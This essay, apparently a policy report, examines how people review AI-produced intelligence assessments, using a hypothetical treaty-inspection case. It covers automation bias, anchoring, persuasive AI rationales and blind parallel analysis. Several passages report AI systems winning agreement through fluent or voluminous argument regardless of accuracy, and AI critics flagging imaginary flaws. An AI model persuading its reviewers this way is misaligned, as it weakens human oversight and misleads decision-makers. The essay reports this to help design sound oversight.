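The evidence that this happens to professionals is mixed. The experts in Rosbach and colleagues' study became somewhat more confident with the AI, from 3.3 to 3.6 on a five-point scale. The soldiers in Nitzl and colleagues' study did not rate their confidence any higher than the group without AI did. Analysts can also express doubt through the probability they give, while people in the film experiments could only answer or decline. The effect on a trained analyst may therefore be much smaller than in those experiments.

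Showing analysts the answers of several AI systems, which will sometimes disagree, might restore some doubt. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, tested this with 348 online participants, who predicted outcomes such as a person's income or whether a defendant would reoffend. Some received advice from one AI model and others from three or five. Participants were more accurate with three models than with one, but five brought no further gain. They relied too much on the advice when all the models agreed. A single dissenting model reduced the pressure to conform, but wide disagreement confused people.

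All of these models had learned from the same 500 cases, so their agreement was weaker evidence than agreement among models trained on different cases. Commercial AI systems may also share much of their training text, so their agreement warrants the same caution.

### People who ignore the advice

Outside the laboratory, an algorithm's advice can have far less influence. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analyse a field experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decides soon after an arrest whether to release the person without payment or require cash bail. For every case, a computer calculated a risk score from the person's age and criminal history and produced a recommendation. The judge saw the score and recommendation in a randomly chosen half of the cases.

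The judge's decision matched the recommendation in 69.9% of cases without the score and 75.5% with it, so seeing the recommendation reduced disagreements by about a fifth. The judge's error rate did not change significantly. Ben-Michael and colleagues estimate that following the recommendation in every case would have been worse than leaving the decision to the judge, mainly because it would have imposed bail on more people who did not need it.

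Those errors were hard to measure because when a judge requires bail, nobody learns how the person would have behaved if released without it. The treaty case has the same problem, since a government that doesn't inspect a data centre never learns what was inside. Randomisation solves part of the problem, because the cases with and without the score should contain the same proportion of people who would have behaved well if released without bail. If the judge released more of those people without bail in one group, the judge must have required bail from fewer of them, so the researchers could compare the two error rates without knowing either exactly.

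The score differs from a modern AI analysis in ways that probably limited its influence. It is a simple points formula that uses no information about the current case beyond the charges, while the judge could also read a police affidavit and hear from the defence. Imai (2025), in a talk also titled *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, reports that the recommendations were useful only when they were extreme. A language model's analysis that draws on the whole treaty file and gives reasons for its conclusion would be harder to disregard.

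Ignoring an algorithm can also be a serious mistake. Kahn and colleagues cite the US warship *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress.

They also report that the cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials, and conclude that such aversion is much more common than automation bias. That figure looks too high, because only about half of the trials had correct advice, and the cadets would have had to reject almost nine in ten correct recommendations. The most likely explanation is that it includes trials in which the cadet's first answer was already right and there was nothing to change.

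Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*, brings together better evidence of underuse. In an experiment by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018), some participants who chose to use a statistical model's forecasts could change ten of them. Collins reanalysed the data and found that their changes made the forecasts worse on average. He also cites Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's (2024) review of 106 experiments, in which people working with AI usually did worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

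Collins concludes that people give AI too little weight more often than too much. The review supports this only where the AI performed better than the person. Where the person performed better, a poor joint result suggests that the person gave the AI too much weight.

### Anchoring or sensible updating

Collins also objects to calling this behaviour anchoring. His main example is *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2022), in which Rastogi and colleagues asked online workers to predict whether students would pass a class. The researchers told the workers that the AI was 85% accurate and chose practice cases that confirmed it. In one of their two experiments, the AI's real accuracy was about 60%. Workers who saw its predictions did worse than unaided workers when the AI was wrong, and the researchers attributed this to anchoring bias.

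The workers who saw the AI's predictions also did better when it was right, and their overall accuracy was about the same as the unaided workers'. Collins argues that they treated the AI as anyone should treat a source they believe to be 85% accurate. To avoid being misled when the AI was wrong, they would have had to ignore it completely. In his view, using information is not a bias just because the information turns out to be bad.

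A short calculation supports him. Suppose a worker is right 60% of the time and the AI's errors are independent of the worker's. When they disagree on a pass-or-fail question, exactly one of them is right, and the chance that it is the AI is

(AI right × worker wrong) / (AI right × worker wrong + AI wrong × worker right)

If the AI is 85% accurate and a worker is 60% accurate, the chance that the AI is right when they disagree is (0.85 × 0.40) / (0.85 × 0.40 + 0.15 × 0.60), or about 79%. If the AI is also only 60% accurate, the chance is 50%. The researchers told workers that the AI was 85% accurate when it was actually 60% accurate. Workers who believed them should have followed the AI in every disagreement, even though this would have gained them nothing.

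The same reasoning applies to much of the other evidence. The pathologists moved about halfway towards an AI that made them more accurate on average, and the cadets trusted a source more when told in the survey that it was well tested. Tversky and Kahneman's wheel experiment showed that people anchor on numbers that carry no information, but when the number comes from a competent adviser, most of these experiments cannot separate anchoring from learning. Experiments that vary whether people see the AI's answer before or after forming their own come closer to separating the two.

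Collins therefore has the stronger argument about a reviewer's own accuracy. But a second opinion also has to be separate evidence, and the reviewer's estimate is less useful for that once they have updated on the AI's answer, even if they did so perfectly rationally.

Suppose the AI system and the treaty analyst each estimate the number of chips at the data centre. Each estimate is typically off by 2,000 chips, and the errors are independent. If the analyst reads the AI's estimate and moves halfway towards it, the analyst's typical error falls to about 1,400, because the two errors partly cancel. On these assumptions, moving halfway gives the smallest typical error.

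The minister then receives the AI's estimate and the analyst's revised one. The typical gap between them is half what it would have been if the analyst had worked alone, so the minister sees more agreement than the evidence justifies. The correlation between the two estimates' errors has risen from 0 to about 0.7. If the minister treats them as separate opinions and averages them, the AI's estimate counts for three quarters of the result and the analyst's original estimate for one quarter. The typical error of that average is about 1,600 chips, which is larger than the typical error of the analyst's revised estimate alone.

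The analyst has done nothing wrong here. A rational analyst and an anchored one can both leave the minister without a second opinion, so whether the analyst was "biased" matters less for the design of a review than it first appears.

### From short answers to long assessments

In nearly all of these experiments, the AI gave a single answer to a narrow question. A strategic assessment may run to many pages, and it influences more than the reader's final estimate, because the AI has also selected the evidence, listed the possible explanations and judged which of them deserve attention. Suppose the AI's assessment of the treaty site discusses only undeclared chips and old cooling equipment as reasons for the high electricity use. An analyst who has read it might never ask whether the site also supplies power to a factory next door. The analyst could keep their own estimate of 30%, with a weight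 of advice of 0, and still have adopted the AI's list of possible explanations.

These experiments would not detect that kind of influence. Kahn and colleagues point out that theirs could only measure people following wrong advice, not people missing something because the AI didn't mention it. To study these omissions, researchers could give analysts the same file, some with an AI assessment and some without, and compare the explanations they consider and the documents they cite as well as their final estimates.

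It is also hard to predict whether the effects would be stronger or weaker in real analytical work. The cadets had seconds for each decision, while an analyst may have days. In another of Rastogi and colleagues' experiments, workers with 25 seconds disagreed with wrong predictions more often than workers with 10, although Collins notes the result was barely significant. More time might help an analyst question the AI, but a long assessment also gives the analyst many more reasons to accept its conclusion. Analysts may also use the same system every day for years, while most of these participants used theirs for a single session.

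The experiments also do not show what happens as AI systems improve. The cadets' AI was fictitious, the Dane County score was a points formula, and the film researchers deliberately chose questions that their chatbot could not answer. A better system would deserve more trust, but its remaining errors might be harder to catch. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied.

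## Criticising a finished analysis and producing one's own

A reviewer who receives a full written assessment, rather than only a figure such as 70%, can examine its reasons and sources. Reviewing an assessment also takes less work than producing one from scratch. How many of the AI's mistakes the reviewer catches depends on whether they are in what the AI wrote or in what it left out.

### Why checking can be easier than producing

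Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,633 takes a lot of trial and error, but anyone given the answer, 89 and 97, can confirm it with one multiplication. Mathematical proofs are also often easier to check than to find, and so is much of an analyst's work. It might take a week to find the one customs record, among thousands, that lists a shipment of server racks to the data centre in the treaty example. Once the AI's assessment cites that record, a reviewer can open it in a minute and see whether the AI described it correctly.

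The reviewer can also choose where to spend their time. If the assessment makes twelve factual claims but its conclusion depends on only three, a reviewer with one day can spend most of it on those three. An analyst writing a separate assessment might spend the same day just reading the file.

Written reasons are especially useful to a reviewer who has information the AI lacks. An analyst who has visited the site and knows that it shares its power supply with a factory will notice at once if the AI attributes all the electricity to computing. *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026) found that explanations improved participants' decisions when they complemented the participants' private information, although participants undervalued such explanations.

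AI researchers have built on the same asymmetry. If a model's work becomes too long or difficult for people to judge unaided, a second model could point out possible flaws, and people would only have to confirm them. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI gave model-written critiques to people looking for flaws in summaries. The critiques helped them find more flaws in about the same time. Most of the extra flaws were minor, but some were serious.

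Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained models to criticise computer code. The models caught more bugs than human contractors who reviewed the code, but they also reported bugs that weren't there. Contractors working with a model caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer imaginary ones.

Models have improved a great deal since then, so these results probably understate what an AI critic can find today. They also come from tasks where a person can check a criticism by running the program or rereading the text. A reviewer has no such way to check an AI critic's objection that the treaty assessment "overstates the member's hostile intent", and could accept an imaginary flaw as easily as a real one.

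AI critics can also make human review less independent. In Saunders' study, assisted reviewers drew on the model's suggestions for most of their critiques and edited only 15.3% of the suggestions they used. They found more flaws, but another AI system had done much of the review. Shi and colleagues found that two models' errors overlapped more with each other than with people's, so a second AI system may well miss what the first one missed.

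### The explanation that nobody considered

A claim is easy to check when it cites specific evidence. If an analysis says that a customs record lists 40 server racks, a reviewer can look at the record. It is much harder to check the claim that no other explanation fits the evidence, because the reviewer has to think of other explanations and go through the file again for each one, which is most of the work of producing an analysis. Many assessments leave this claim unstated and discuss only the explanations their author thought of.

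In the treaty example, suppose the AI's assessment makes twelve accurate claims about electricity use, cooling equipment and imports. It considers two explanations for the high power use, giving undeclared chips a 70% probability and inefficient old cooling equipment 30%. A checker opens all twelve sources, confirms every figure and reports no errors. Neither the AI nor the checker has considered that the factory next door might explain the power use.

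If the factory accounts for the evidence as well as undeclared chips do and was as plausible to begin with, adding it gives the three explanations weights of 70, 30 and 70. The probability of undeclared chips then falls to 70/170, or about 41%. The government demands an inspection only above 50%, so it would now wait, even though all twelve claims are still true. Even a weaker case for the factory would change the decision, because any weight above 40 brings the estimate below 50%.

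Similarly, a checker who follows the AI's citations will miss a source the AI never opened, such as the regional grid operator's list of every customer on the line.

The AI may also have answered the wrong question. The treaty covers chips that a member operates, while the AI may have estimated the chance that the site holds more chips than the member declared. If the extra chips are sitting in crates, the AI's answer would be correct but irrelevant to the treaty. A checker who only compares the assessment with its sources will miss this mistake, because finding it requires comparing the assessment with the treaty.

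Critics find some omissions. In Saunders' experiment, the category that grew most with the model's help was "coverage", meaning that a summary had left out something relevant. But those reviewers could compare the summary with the text it summarised, whereas the factory may not appear anywhere in the analyst's file. A government could sensibly tell its checkers to list explanations that the assessment does not discuss, but they would then be producing part of an analysis with the AI's list already in mind.

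### How a rationale wins agreement

A written rationale can also make reviewers less likely to object to a conclusion when they should. The best test of this took place in a real selection process at MIT Solve, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology programme that supports social enterprises and screens thousands of applications a year. In *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues asked 72 experts and 156 community evaluators, most of them business students, to screen 48 applications to MIT Solve's 2024 health challenge.

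The researchers randomly assigned each evaluator to two of three conditions: no AI recommendation, a recommendation from OpenAI's GPT-4 to pass or reject the application, or the same recommendation with a written rationale. Some grounds for rejection were factual, such as the lack of a prototype, while others were matters of judgment, such as whether the application was good enough to deserve an outside reviewer's time. The table gives the share of decisions that matched GPT-4's recommendation.

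| GPT-4's recommendation | No AI | Bare recommendation | With rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Reject on factual grounds | 59% | 82% | 79% |
| Reject on grounds of judgment | 24% | 44% | 56% |

The rationale made no significant difference when evaluators could look up the relevant fact in the application. On matters of judgment, it raised agreement by about 12 percentage points over the bare recommendation. Without AI, evaluators would have passed 76% of these applications. The bare recommendation reversed about 27% of those decisions, and the recommendation with a rationale about 42%. The experts were as susceptible as the community evaluators.

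The rationale did not lead to better choices. Outside judges rated the applications selected by evaluators with the bare recommendation above those selected by either of the other groups. In a later version, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, both groups with AI did better than the group without it, but the rationale brought no improvement over the bare recommendation. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes the newest version, in which rationales led evaluators to reject more ideas that an expert panel would have let through. The versions differ on whether AI with a rationale is better than no AI, but the rationale did not help in any of them.

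The evaluators had two and a half minutes per application, far less than an analyst would normally have. Even those without a recommendation could open an AI-written summary, so the comparison group was not entirely free of AI influence. "Better" here means better in the opinion of other judges, since nobody yet knows which enterprises will succeed.

Still, the difference between factual and judgment-based grounds matters for strategic analysis. In the treaty assessment, the analyst can look up how much electricity the site uses but must judge whether the excess means undeclared chips. If the pattern carries over, a rationale would have the most influence on that judgment.

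Agreement can rise without accuracy because a language model can write a fluent case for a wrong answer as well as for a right one. People who are wrong often struggle to defend their position, so readers have learned to treat a good argument as a sign of a good answer. Take a reviewer who correctly believes that the AI is right 70% of the time, but who also assumes that a convincing rationale is twice as likely to accompany a right answer as a wrong one. After reading a convincing rationale, the reviewer will think that the chance that the AI is right is

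(0.7 × 2) / (0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 1) = 82%

If the AI's rationales are equally convincing whether it is right or wrong, the true chance is still 70%, and the reviewer has become more confident for no good reason. An agency could test for this by asking the same system to argue for the opposite conclusion. If its case for a 30% probability reads as well as its case for 70%, reviewers should give little weight to how well its arguments are written.

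Marusich, Kozuch Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, asked 320 online participants to predict whether a person earned more than a certain amount or whether a student would pass a course. All of them saw an AI's prediction, and most also saw a neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. Explanations made participants follow the AI more often both when it was right and when it was wrong, and accuracy did not change significantly. In signal detection terms, the explanations made participants more willing to accept advice without improving their ability to tell good advice from bad. The more persuasive explanations may have reduced that ability, although this comes from an exploratory analysis.

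SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) describes an experiment by Ruth Cohen, Sarit Kraus and colleagues in which people caught 16.2% of an AI's errors when it gave a fluent explanation, and 37.5% when it gave only its estimated probability of being right. In a revised version of their paper, however, the researchers report that the differences between the four kinds of support they tested fell just short of statistical significance (p = .055). They now conclude that no single kind works best for every task.

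Expertise seems to help in some fields and not in others. According to *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (Zewe, 2026), clinicians diagnosing skin disease were more likely than non-experts to catch the AI's errors, but the experts at MIT Solve had no such advantage. This may be because clinicians, like radiologists, often learn later whether they were right. An engineer reviewing claims about cooling equipment may be in a similar position, but an analyst judging why a government would hide chips is probably closer to the evaluators at MIT Solve.

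### Persuasion by volume

A strategic assessment is usually much longer than these rationales, and its length may make it more persuasive. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, asked people to rate their agreement with a policy before and after discussing it by text with an AI system or a human persuader. The AI systems moved people's ratings 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale than elite debaters did, even though the debaters included four world champions and had prepared for about eight hours.

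The AI systems wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited an AI system to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The limit also cut checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also poor at noticing inaccuracy. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had "lied or made things up".

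These AI systems had instructions to persuade, which a system writing an intelligence assessment normally would not. The participants were members of the public, and their conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. An analyst with a day and access to the sources should be better at spotting false claims. But a 15-page assessment can easily contain more claims than anyone has time to check, and Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that people may take a large number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. A short assessment containing only the claims its conclusion depends on would probably be easier to review.

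Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. This decline would not help a minister who must decide this week whether to demand an inspection.

### Devil's advocates

One traditional way for organisations to guard against premature agreement is to appoint a devil's advocate, who argues against the prevailing view whatever they privately believe. Spirituality & Health's *How to make the best decisions* (2018) contains psychologist Charlan Nemeth's account of an experiment comparing this with sincere dissent. Each participant favoured low compensation in a legal case and learned that two other group members agreed. In some groups, another member argued for high compensation. Participants heard either that this dissenter sincerely held the view or that the experimenter had asked the dissenter to play devil's advocate.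 The arguments were identical because the researchers had written them in advance.

*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) reports that, in earlier work, a devil's advocate mainly led people to strengthen their existing view instead of exploring others. In the paper's own experiment, sincere dissent produced better results than devil's advocacy, based on the number and ratings of the solutions people came up with. Nemeth's explanation, in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, is that a person who truly disagrees stimulates others to think, while there is little point in arguing with somebody who is pretending.

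Devil's advocacy still has uses. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro compared it with dialectic inquiry, in which people develop a rival plan from opposing assumptions. Among 25 groups working on a complex planning task, those with a devil's advocate produced better assumptions but took longer to make a plan. This suggests that a devil's advocate could help a government examine the assumptions in an AI's assessment. The experiment does not contradict Nemeth's case for sincere dissent, because both methods it tested assign people a side.

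When a government instructs an AI system to attack the system's own assessment, the AI resembles a devil's advocate, because everyone knows it would argue the other side on request. Nemeth's experiments did not test AI, but if her findings extend to it, officials may find its objections easy to dismiss. An analyst who worked through the treaty file alone and arrived at 30% holds that view sincerely, so asking for a separate analysis can produce real disagreement.

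### Competing hypotheses

Analysis of competing hypotheses, or ACH, is a more structured way to challenge an assessment. The CIA veteran Richards Heuer developed it to stop analysts from looking only for evidence that supports their favoured explanation, and US and British government handbooks recommend it. In *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, Heuer describes eight steps. The analyst lists the possible explanations, draws a table with a column for each, and marks whether each piece of evidence is consistent with each explanation. The analyst then treats the explanation with the least evidence against it as the most likely.

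The table can show that a piece of evidence is less informative than it seems. In the treaty case, high electricity use is consistent with undeclared chips, old cooling equipment and a factory on the same supply, so on its own it does little to show which explanation is right. An assessment that spends five pages on electricity may look thorough without giving any more reason to believe in undeclared chips than in the alternatives.

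Experiments have not supported Heuer's description of the method as "surprisingly effective". Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, tested it on 50 analysts at a British intelligence organisation, half of whom had just learned ACH in a half-day session. The analysts had to decide which of four fictitious tribes a captured man belonged to, using 12 pieces of evidence and each tribe's share of the population. Only 36% of the ACH group and 33% of the untrained group chose the most likely tribe, which had a probability of 46%. Guessing would have given 25%.

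ACH may have distracted analysts from the population figures, which the method does not tell them to use. Only 12% of the ACH group took these figures into account, compared with 52% of the untrained group. Analysts needed the figures because the evidence fitted the correct tribe and the smallest tribe about equally well. It raised the probability of the correct tribe from 30%, its share of the population, to 46%, and that of the smallest tribe from 5% to 8%. This multiplied the two probabilities by about 1.5 and 1.6 respectively, so only the population figures showed that the correct tribe was much more likely than the smallest.

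The training did improve some habits. In the ACH group, 60% checked how their conclusion would change if an assumption were different, compared with 4% of the untrained group, and they were more likely to identify all the relevant evidence. But 9 of the 25 reached a conclusion that did not match their own table. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) found that the ACH group in the same experiment also gave less coherent and slightly less accurate probabilities.

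The experiment did not test whether ACH helps people think of a missing explanation, because the researchers supplied all four explanations. Dhami and colleagues cite two small studies that did count the explanations people generated. The participants, 27 junior engineers with no experience of analysis, did not consistently do better with ACH than with other techniques, but this is too little evidence to settle the question.

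A review of AI analysis depends heavily on where the reviewer gets the table's columns. If the reviewer copies them from the AI's assessment of the treaty site, the table will have columns for undeclared chips and old cooling equipment but none for the factory, and filling in every cell correctly will not fix that omission.

### Which faults each review finds

The table below compares a reviewer who checks the AI's assessment with an analyst who answers the same question from the same file without seeing that assessment. The comparison is an inference from the evidence above, since those experiments did not compare the two approaches directly.

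| Fault in the AI's assessment | Checking the assessment | Writing a separate analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Misread figure or invented source | Good chance of finding it by opening the source | Finds it only if the answers differ and someone traces the reason |
| Weak conclusion from accurate figures | Can find it, but a fluent rationale may win the reviewer over | Good chance of revealing it through a different estimate |
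| Missing explanation | Likely to miss it | May find it, if the analyst thinks more widely than the AI |
| Important source outside the file | Misses it unless the reviewer searches beyond the citations | Misses it unless the analyst can collect new material |
| Wrong question | Finds it only if the reviewer compares the question with the decision | Misses it if the analyst accepts the same question |

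A separate analysis does little about the last two faults unless the government gives the analyst freedom to look for new sources and challenge the question. It can also leave factual errors undetected. If the AI and the analyst both arrive at 70%, nobody may notice that one of the AI's twelve claims is false, and the minister may repeat that claim in public.

Checking is therefore the better use of an analyst's time when the conclusion depends on facts that somebody can look up, as it did with the ship's cargo manifest. When it depends on what accurate facts mean, or on whether the AI considered the right explanations, the government needs an analyst to work through the evidence separately. The same person can do both jobs if they write their own analysis before checking the AI's, because once they have read the AI's assessment they can no longer find out which explanations they would have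 thought of alone.

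## Running a blind parallel analysis

In a blind parallel analysis, human analysts answer the same question as the AI system and record their answer before they see any AI conclusion. A neutral person writes the question, and somebody else chooses a fixed set of evidence and records how they chose it. The analysts and the AI then work separately, and the analysts write down their answer and reasons. A coordinator locks that record before anyone opens the AI's analysis and lists the differences. Forensic laboratories and breast-screening centres already use parts of this procedure.

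### Fingerprints and mammograms

After the Madrid train bombings, senior FBI examiners wrongly declared with "100%" certainty that a fingerprint from the scene belonged to Brandon Mayfield, a Muslim lawyer in Oregon. *A practical tool for information management in forensic decisions* (Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues, 2022) describes how the error built up. A computer search had listed Mayfield's print as similar. The examiners compared the two prints side by side without first analysing each one alone, and they knew he was on an FBI watch list. The verifiers knew that the first examiner had already declared a match. A government repeats much of this sequence when it asks one analyst to confirm an AI's answer and a second analyst to confirm the first analyst's conclusion.

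One remedy is linear sequential unmasking, which *Context Management Toolbox* (2015) proposed for forensic work. The examiner analyses the print from the crime scene and writes down what it shows before seeing the suspect's print. In *Linear Sequential Unmasking–Expanded (LSU-E)* (2021), Dror and Kukucka extended the idea to expert decisions in general. Experts start with the evidence itself, then receive everything else in order, with the most objective, most relevant and least suggestive material first.

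*Biased and Biasing* (Dror, 2025) reports that in April 2024 an Oregon court barred prosecutors from telling jurors that a second firearms examiner had verified the first examiner's conclusions, because the second examiner already knew them before starting the verification.

Breast screening shows how blinding affects disagreement between readers in routine work. In England, two readers examine each woman's mammograms, and a third reader or a group decides when they disagree. Some centres hide the first reader's decision from the second and others don't. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) compared the two arrangements in data on 1,119,191 women. When the first reader wanted to recall a woman for more tests, the second reader disagreed in 38.6% of cases if blinded and 33.0% if not. About one in seven disagreements therefore seems to disappear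 when the second reader can see the first decision, and those cases don't go to a third reader or group. When the first reader saw no reason for a recall, blinding made almost no difference.

Of the women recalled, 22.1% had cancer at centres where the second reader was blind, compared with 20.6% at centres where the second reader was not. The cancer detection rate was about the same in both groups. Cooper and colleagues did not assign centres at random, and even the first readers recalled slightly fewer women at centres where the second reader was blind. Other differences between centres may therefore explain part of the result.

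The effect is modest, but these readers each examine at least 5,000 mammograms a year and have a firm routine. An analyst facing a new question about a foreign government has no such routine and might rely more on an earlier answer.

### Writing the question

An official in the minister's office, the AI's operator or an outside coordinator could write the question. The official knows which decision depends on the answer, but may also know which answer the minister wants. The operator can word a question precisely, but may have seen the AI's output. A coordinator from outside both offices is safer, provided they ask the minister's office what the decision is and finish writing the question before the AI runs. Someone who has already read the AI's argument could easily write "How likely is it that the excess electricity use indicates undeclared chips?" and think the wording is neutral.

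Dror gives a similar example from police work. Officers who want a witness to identify a person in a video should ask whether the witness recognises anyone, because asking about a particular suspect tells the witness whom to look for.

The coordinator can ask analysts an open question, a narrow one, or both, as long as they answer the open one first. An open question, such as "What explains the site's electricity use?", can bring out explanations that nobody has thought of, but the answers are hard to compare. A narrow question, such as "On 1 March, was the member operating more advanced chips at the site than it had declared?", produces a probability that the minister can compare with the AI's. The word "operating" also excludes chips sitting in crates, which the treaty doesn't cover.

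To test the question's wording, the coordinator can show it to a few colleagues who know nothing about the case and ask which answer the author seems to expect. If most think the author expects a "yes", the question needs rewriting. Any flaw in the wording that this test misses will appear at the last step, when it turns out that the AI counted chips in storage and the analysts didn't.

### Fixing the evidence

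If the analysts and the AI work from the same file, any difference between their answers comes from judgment or a mistake in reading, but they will all miss whatever the file lacks. Analysts who are allowed to search for themselves can find missing documents, such as the grid operator's customer list, but it becomes harder to tell why their answer differs from the AI's. A practical compromise is to ask each analyst for a first answer based on the common file and a list of the documents they would want next. If the evidence officer finds any of them, the analysts can add a second, dated answer, still without seeing the AI's.

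The evidence officer, who selects the evidence, should not be one of the analysts. Dror recommends the same separation in forensics, where an investigator who collects fingerprints at a crime scene should not later compare them in the laboratory. The evidence officer logs the search terms, the archives searched, and which documents were left out and why.

Quigley-McBride and colleagues offer a worksheet for deciding the order in which reviewers see the evidence. Staff rate each item from 1 to 5 for how strongly it suggests a conclusion, how much its meaning depends on the reader, and how irrelevant it is to the task. Reviewers see items with high scores late or not at all. Another examiner's opinion gets a 4 for suggestiveness and a 5 for irrelevance. In the treaty file, the photographs and electricity readings would come first and an allied service's assessment last. The scores are informed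 suggestions, and the worksheet doesn't specify how high a score justifies withholding an item altogether.

Forensic practice needs adapting for treaty analysis, because a treaty analyst needs to know whether the member has cheated before, whereas a fingerprint examiner doesn't need the suspect's criminal record. In the experiment by Dhami and colleagues, many analysts went wrong because they ignored background figures. An evidence officer should therefore usually delay giving analysts context instead of withholding it.

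An empty exclusion log is a warning sign because it suggests that nobody consciously decided what to leave out. A file in which every document bears on the same explanation is also a warning sign.

### Choosing the analysts

A separate team can bring its own bias, as happened in the United States in 1976. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outside advisers, believed the intelligence agencies' joint estimates were underrating Soviet strategic weapons, and it proposed a competing analysis. William Colby, then Director of Central Intelligence, put the proposal off, but his successor, George Bush, agreed to it. Three groups of outsiders, together known as Team B, received the same data as the agencies' own analysts, Team A. The two teams wrote their drafts largely separately and then held three formal meetings.

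The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (1978) found that two of the three groups, which dealt with technical questions, "clearly made a constructive contribution", with give-and-take on both sides. The third group dealt with Soviet objectives. Its members came from only one part of the range of expert opinion, and the committee concluded that this had "predetermined" the outcome. The group also spent much of its effort criticising old estimates, although the agreed task was to produce alternatives to the current one.

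In *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, Garthoff compared the third group's report with what was later learned about the Soviet Union and found that almost all its criticisms of the official estimate were wrong. For example, the group expected the Soviets to have 500 Backfire bombers by 1984, but they had 235. All the errors he lists on specific weapons exaggerated the danger. He also acknowledges that official estimates in the 1960s had underestimated future Soviet missile numbers, so the board had some reason to worry.

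The exercise still has defenders. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) argues that US assessments still show some of the faults at issue then, such as viewing each weapons programme in isolation. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, in separate views attached to the Senate report, argued that a panel meant to find out why the estimates had been misleading should naturally consist of people who disagreed with them. He added that anyone who dislikes a panel's findings will call it biased.

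Moynihan's argument works for a red team but not for a second opinion. When members are chosen for their conclusions, those conclusions reflect who picked them, and the minister learns little about the Soviet Union. Team B was also never blind, since its members knew the official estimates and their task was to see whether the data would support a different conclusion.

People who want a particular answer should not choose the analysts, and a team of known AI sceptics would be as poor a choice as a team of enthusiasts. A coordinator could draw names at random from everyone with the right clearance and knowledge, which is fair but may by chance produce two analysts who think alike. Or the coordinator could pick people with different starting views, which guarantees variety but requires somebody to judge what those views are. Either way, each analyst can write down a rough probability before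 opening the file. If they all begin at 10%, or all at 90%, the coordinator knows in advance that the team is lopsided.

### Keeping the analysts and the AI apart

A manager can ask analysts not to look at the AI's answer, or can make it impossible for them to look. Asking is easy and keeps the system available for other work, but it relies on analysts to comply. In breast screening centres, for example, software replaces the first reader's opinion with the word "Entered", but the second reader can still find the opinion in the paper notes. Cooper and colleagues think second readers rarely do this because they are so busy. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* reports that UK systems also let second readers switch the blind off. An analyst who has a week for one file has more time to look, so a government should restrict access to the AI's output and log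 every attempt to open it.

The rules have to say that the work is blind, because a second check isn't necessarily blind. European guidelines suggest that two readers examine each mammogram, but *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* points out that the guidelines don't specify whether the readings should be independent.

Analysts should also work separately until they have recorded their answers, or the minister may get a single opinion presented as two. The drawback is that analysts often improve their thinking by talking to each other. They can still put questions to a specialist, such as a cooling engineer, through the coordinator, who keeps a record of what each side said.

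A simple way to test for leaks is to have each analyst write down, before the coordinator opens the AI's analysis, what they think it concluded and how they formed that impression. If an analyst whose own estimate is 30% guesses that the AI's estimate is also about 30%, they are probably assuming that others think alike. They may have heard something about the AI's analysis if they instead guess "about 70%, because of the electricity".

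### Writing the record and locking it

The record should include a probability, the main reasons for it, the alternatives the analyst considered, and the evidence that would change the analyst's mind. The probability makes the answer comparable with the AI's. An analyst who thinks the file contains too little evidence can add a range or a confidence rating.

A one-page record takes about an hour, while a full written assessment may take days. Writing the full assessment makes analysts work through the gaps in their argument and gives the coordinator more to compare. The one-page record is usually enough if the analyst gives each alternative its own probability, because "other explanations are possible" could mean anything from 2% to 50%.

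The entry about what would change an analyst's mind is easy to fill in badly, and Team B is a good case to test it against. Garthoff notes that US intelligence had found no sign that the Soviets were developing a way to detect submarines without listening for them, and that Team B regarded the absence of information as ominous. But if finding a programme would raise an analyst's estimate of the threat, failing to find one after a serious search should lower it at least a little. An analyst who can name no evidence that would lower their estimate, or only evidence that nobody could ever obtain, has probably decided the matter on other grounds.

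The coordinator then locks the record. A time-stamped shared folder may be enough in a small office, while a larger one might leave a sealed copy with an inspector who has no stake in the result. Until the AI's analysis is opened, analysts may add dated corrections but may not overwrite the original. Quigley-McBride and colleagues suggest the same approach for fingerprints, where examiners record a decision before seeing the computer's similarity scores and must explain in writing any change they make afterward.

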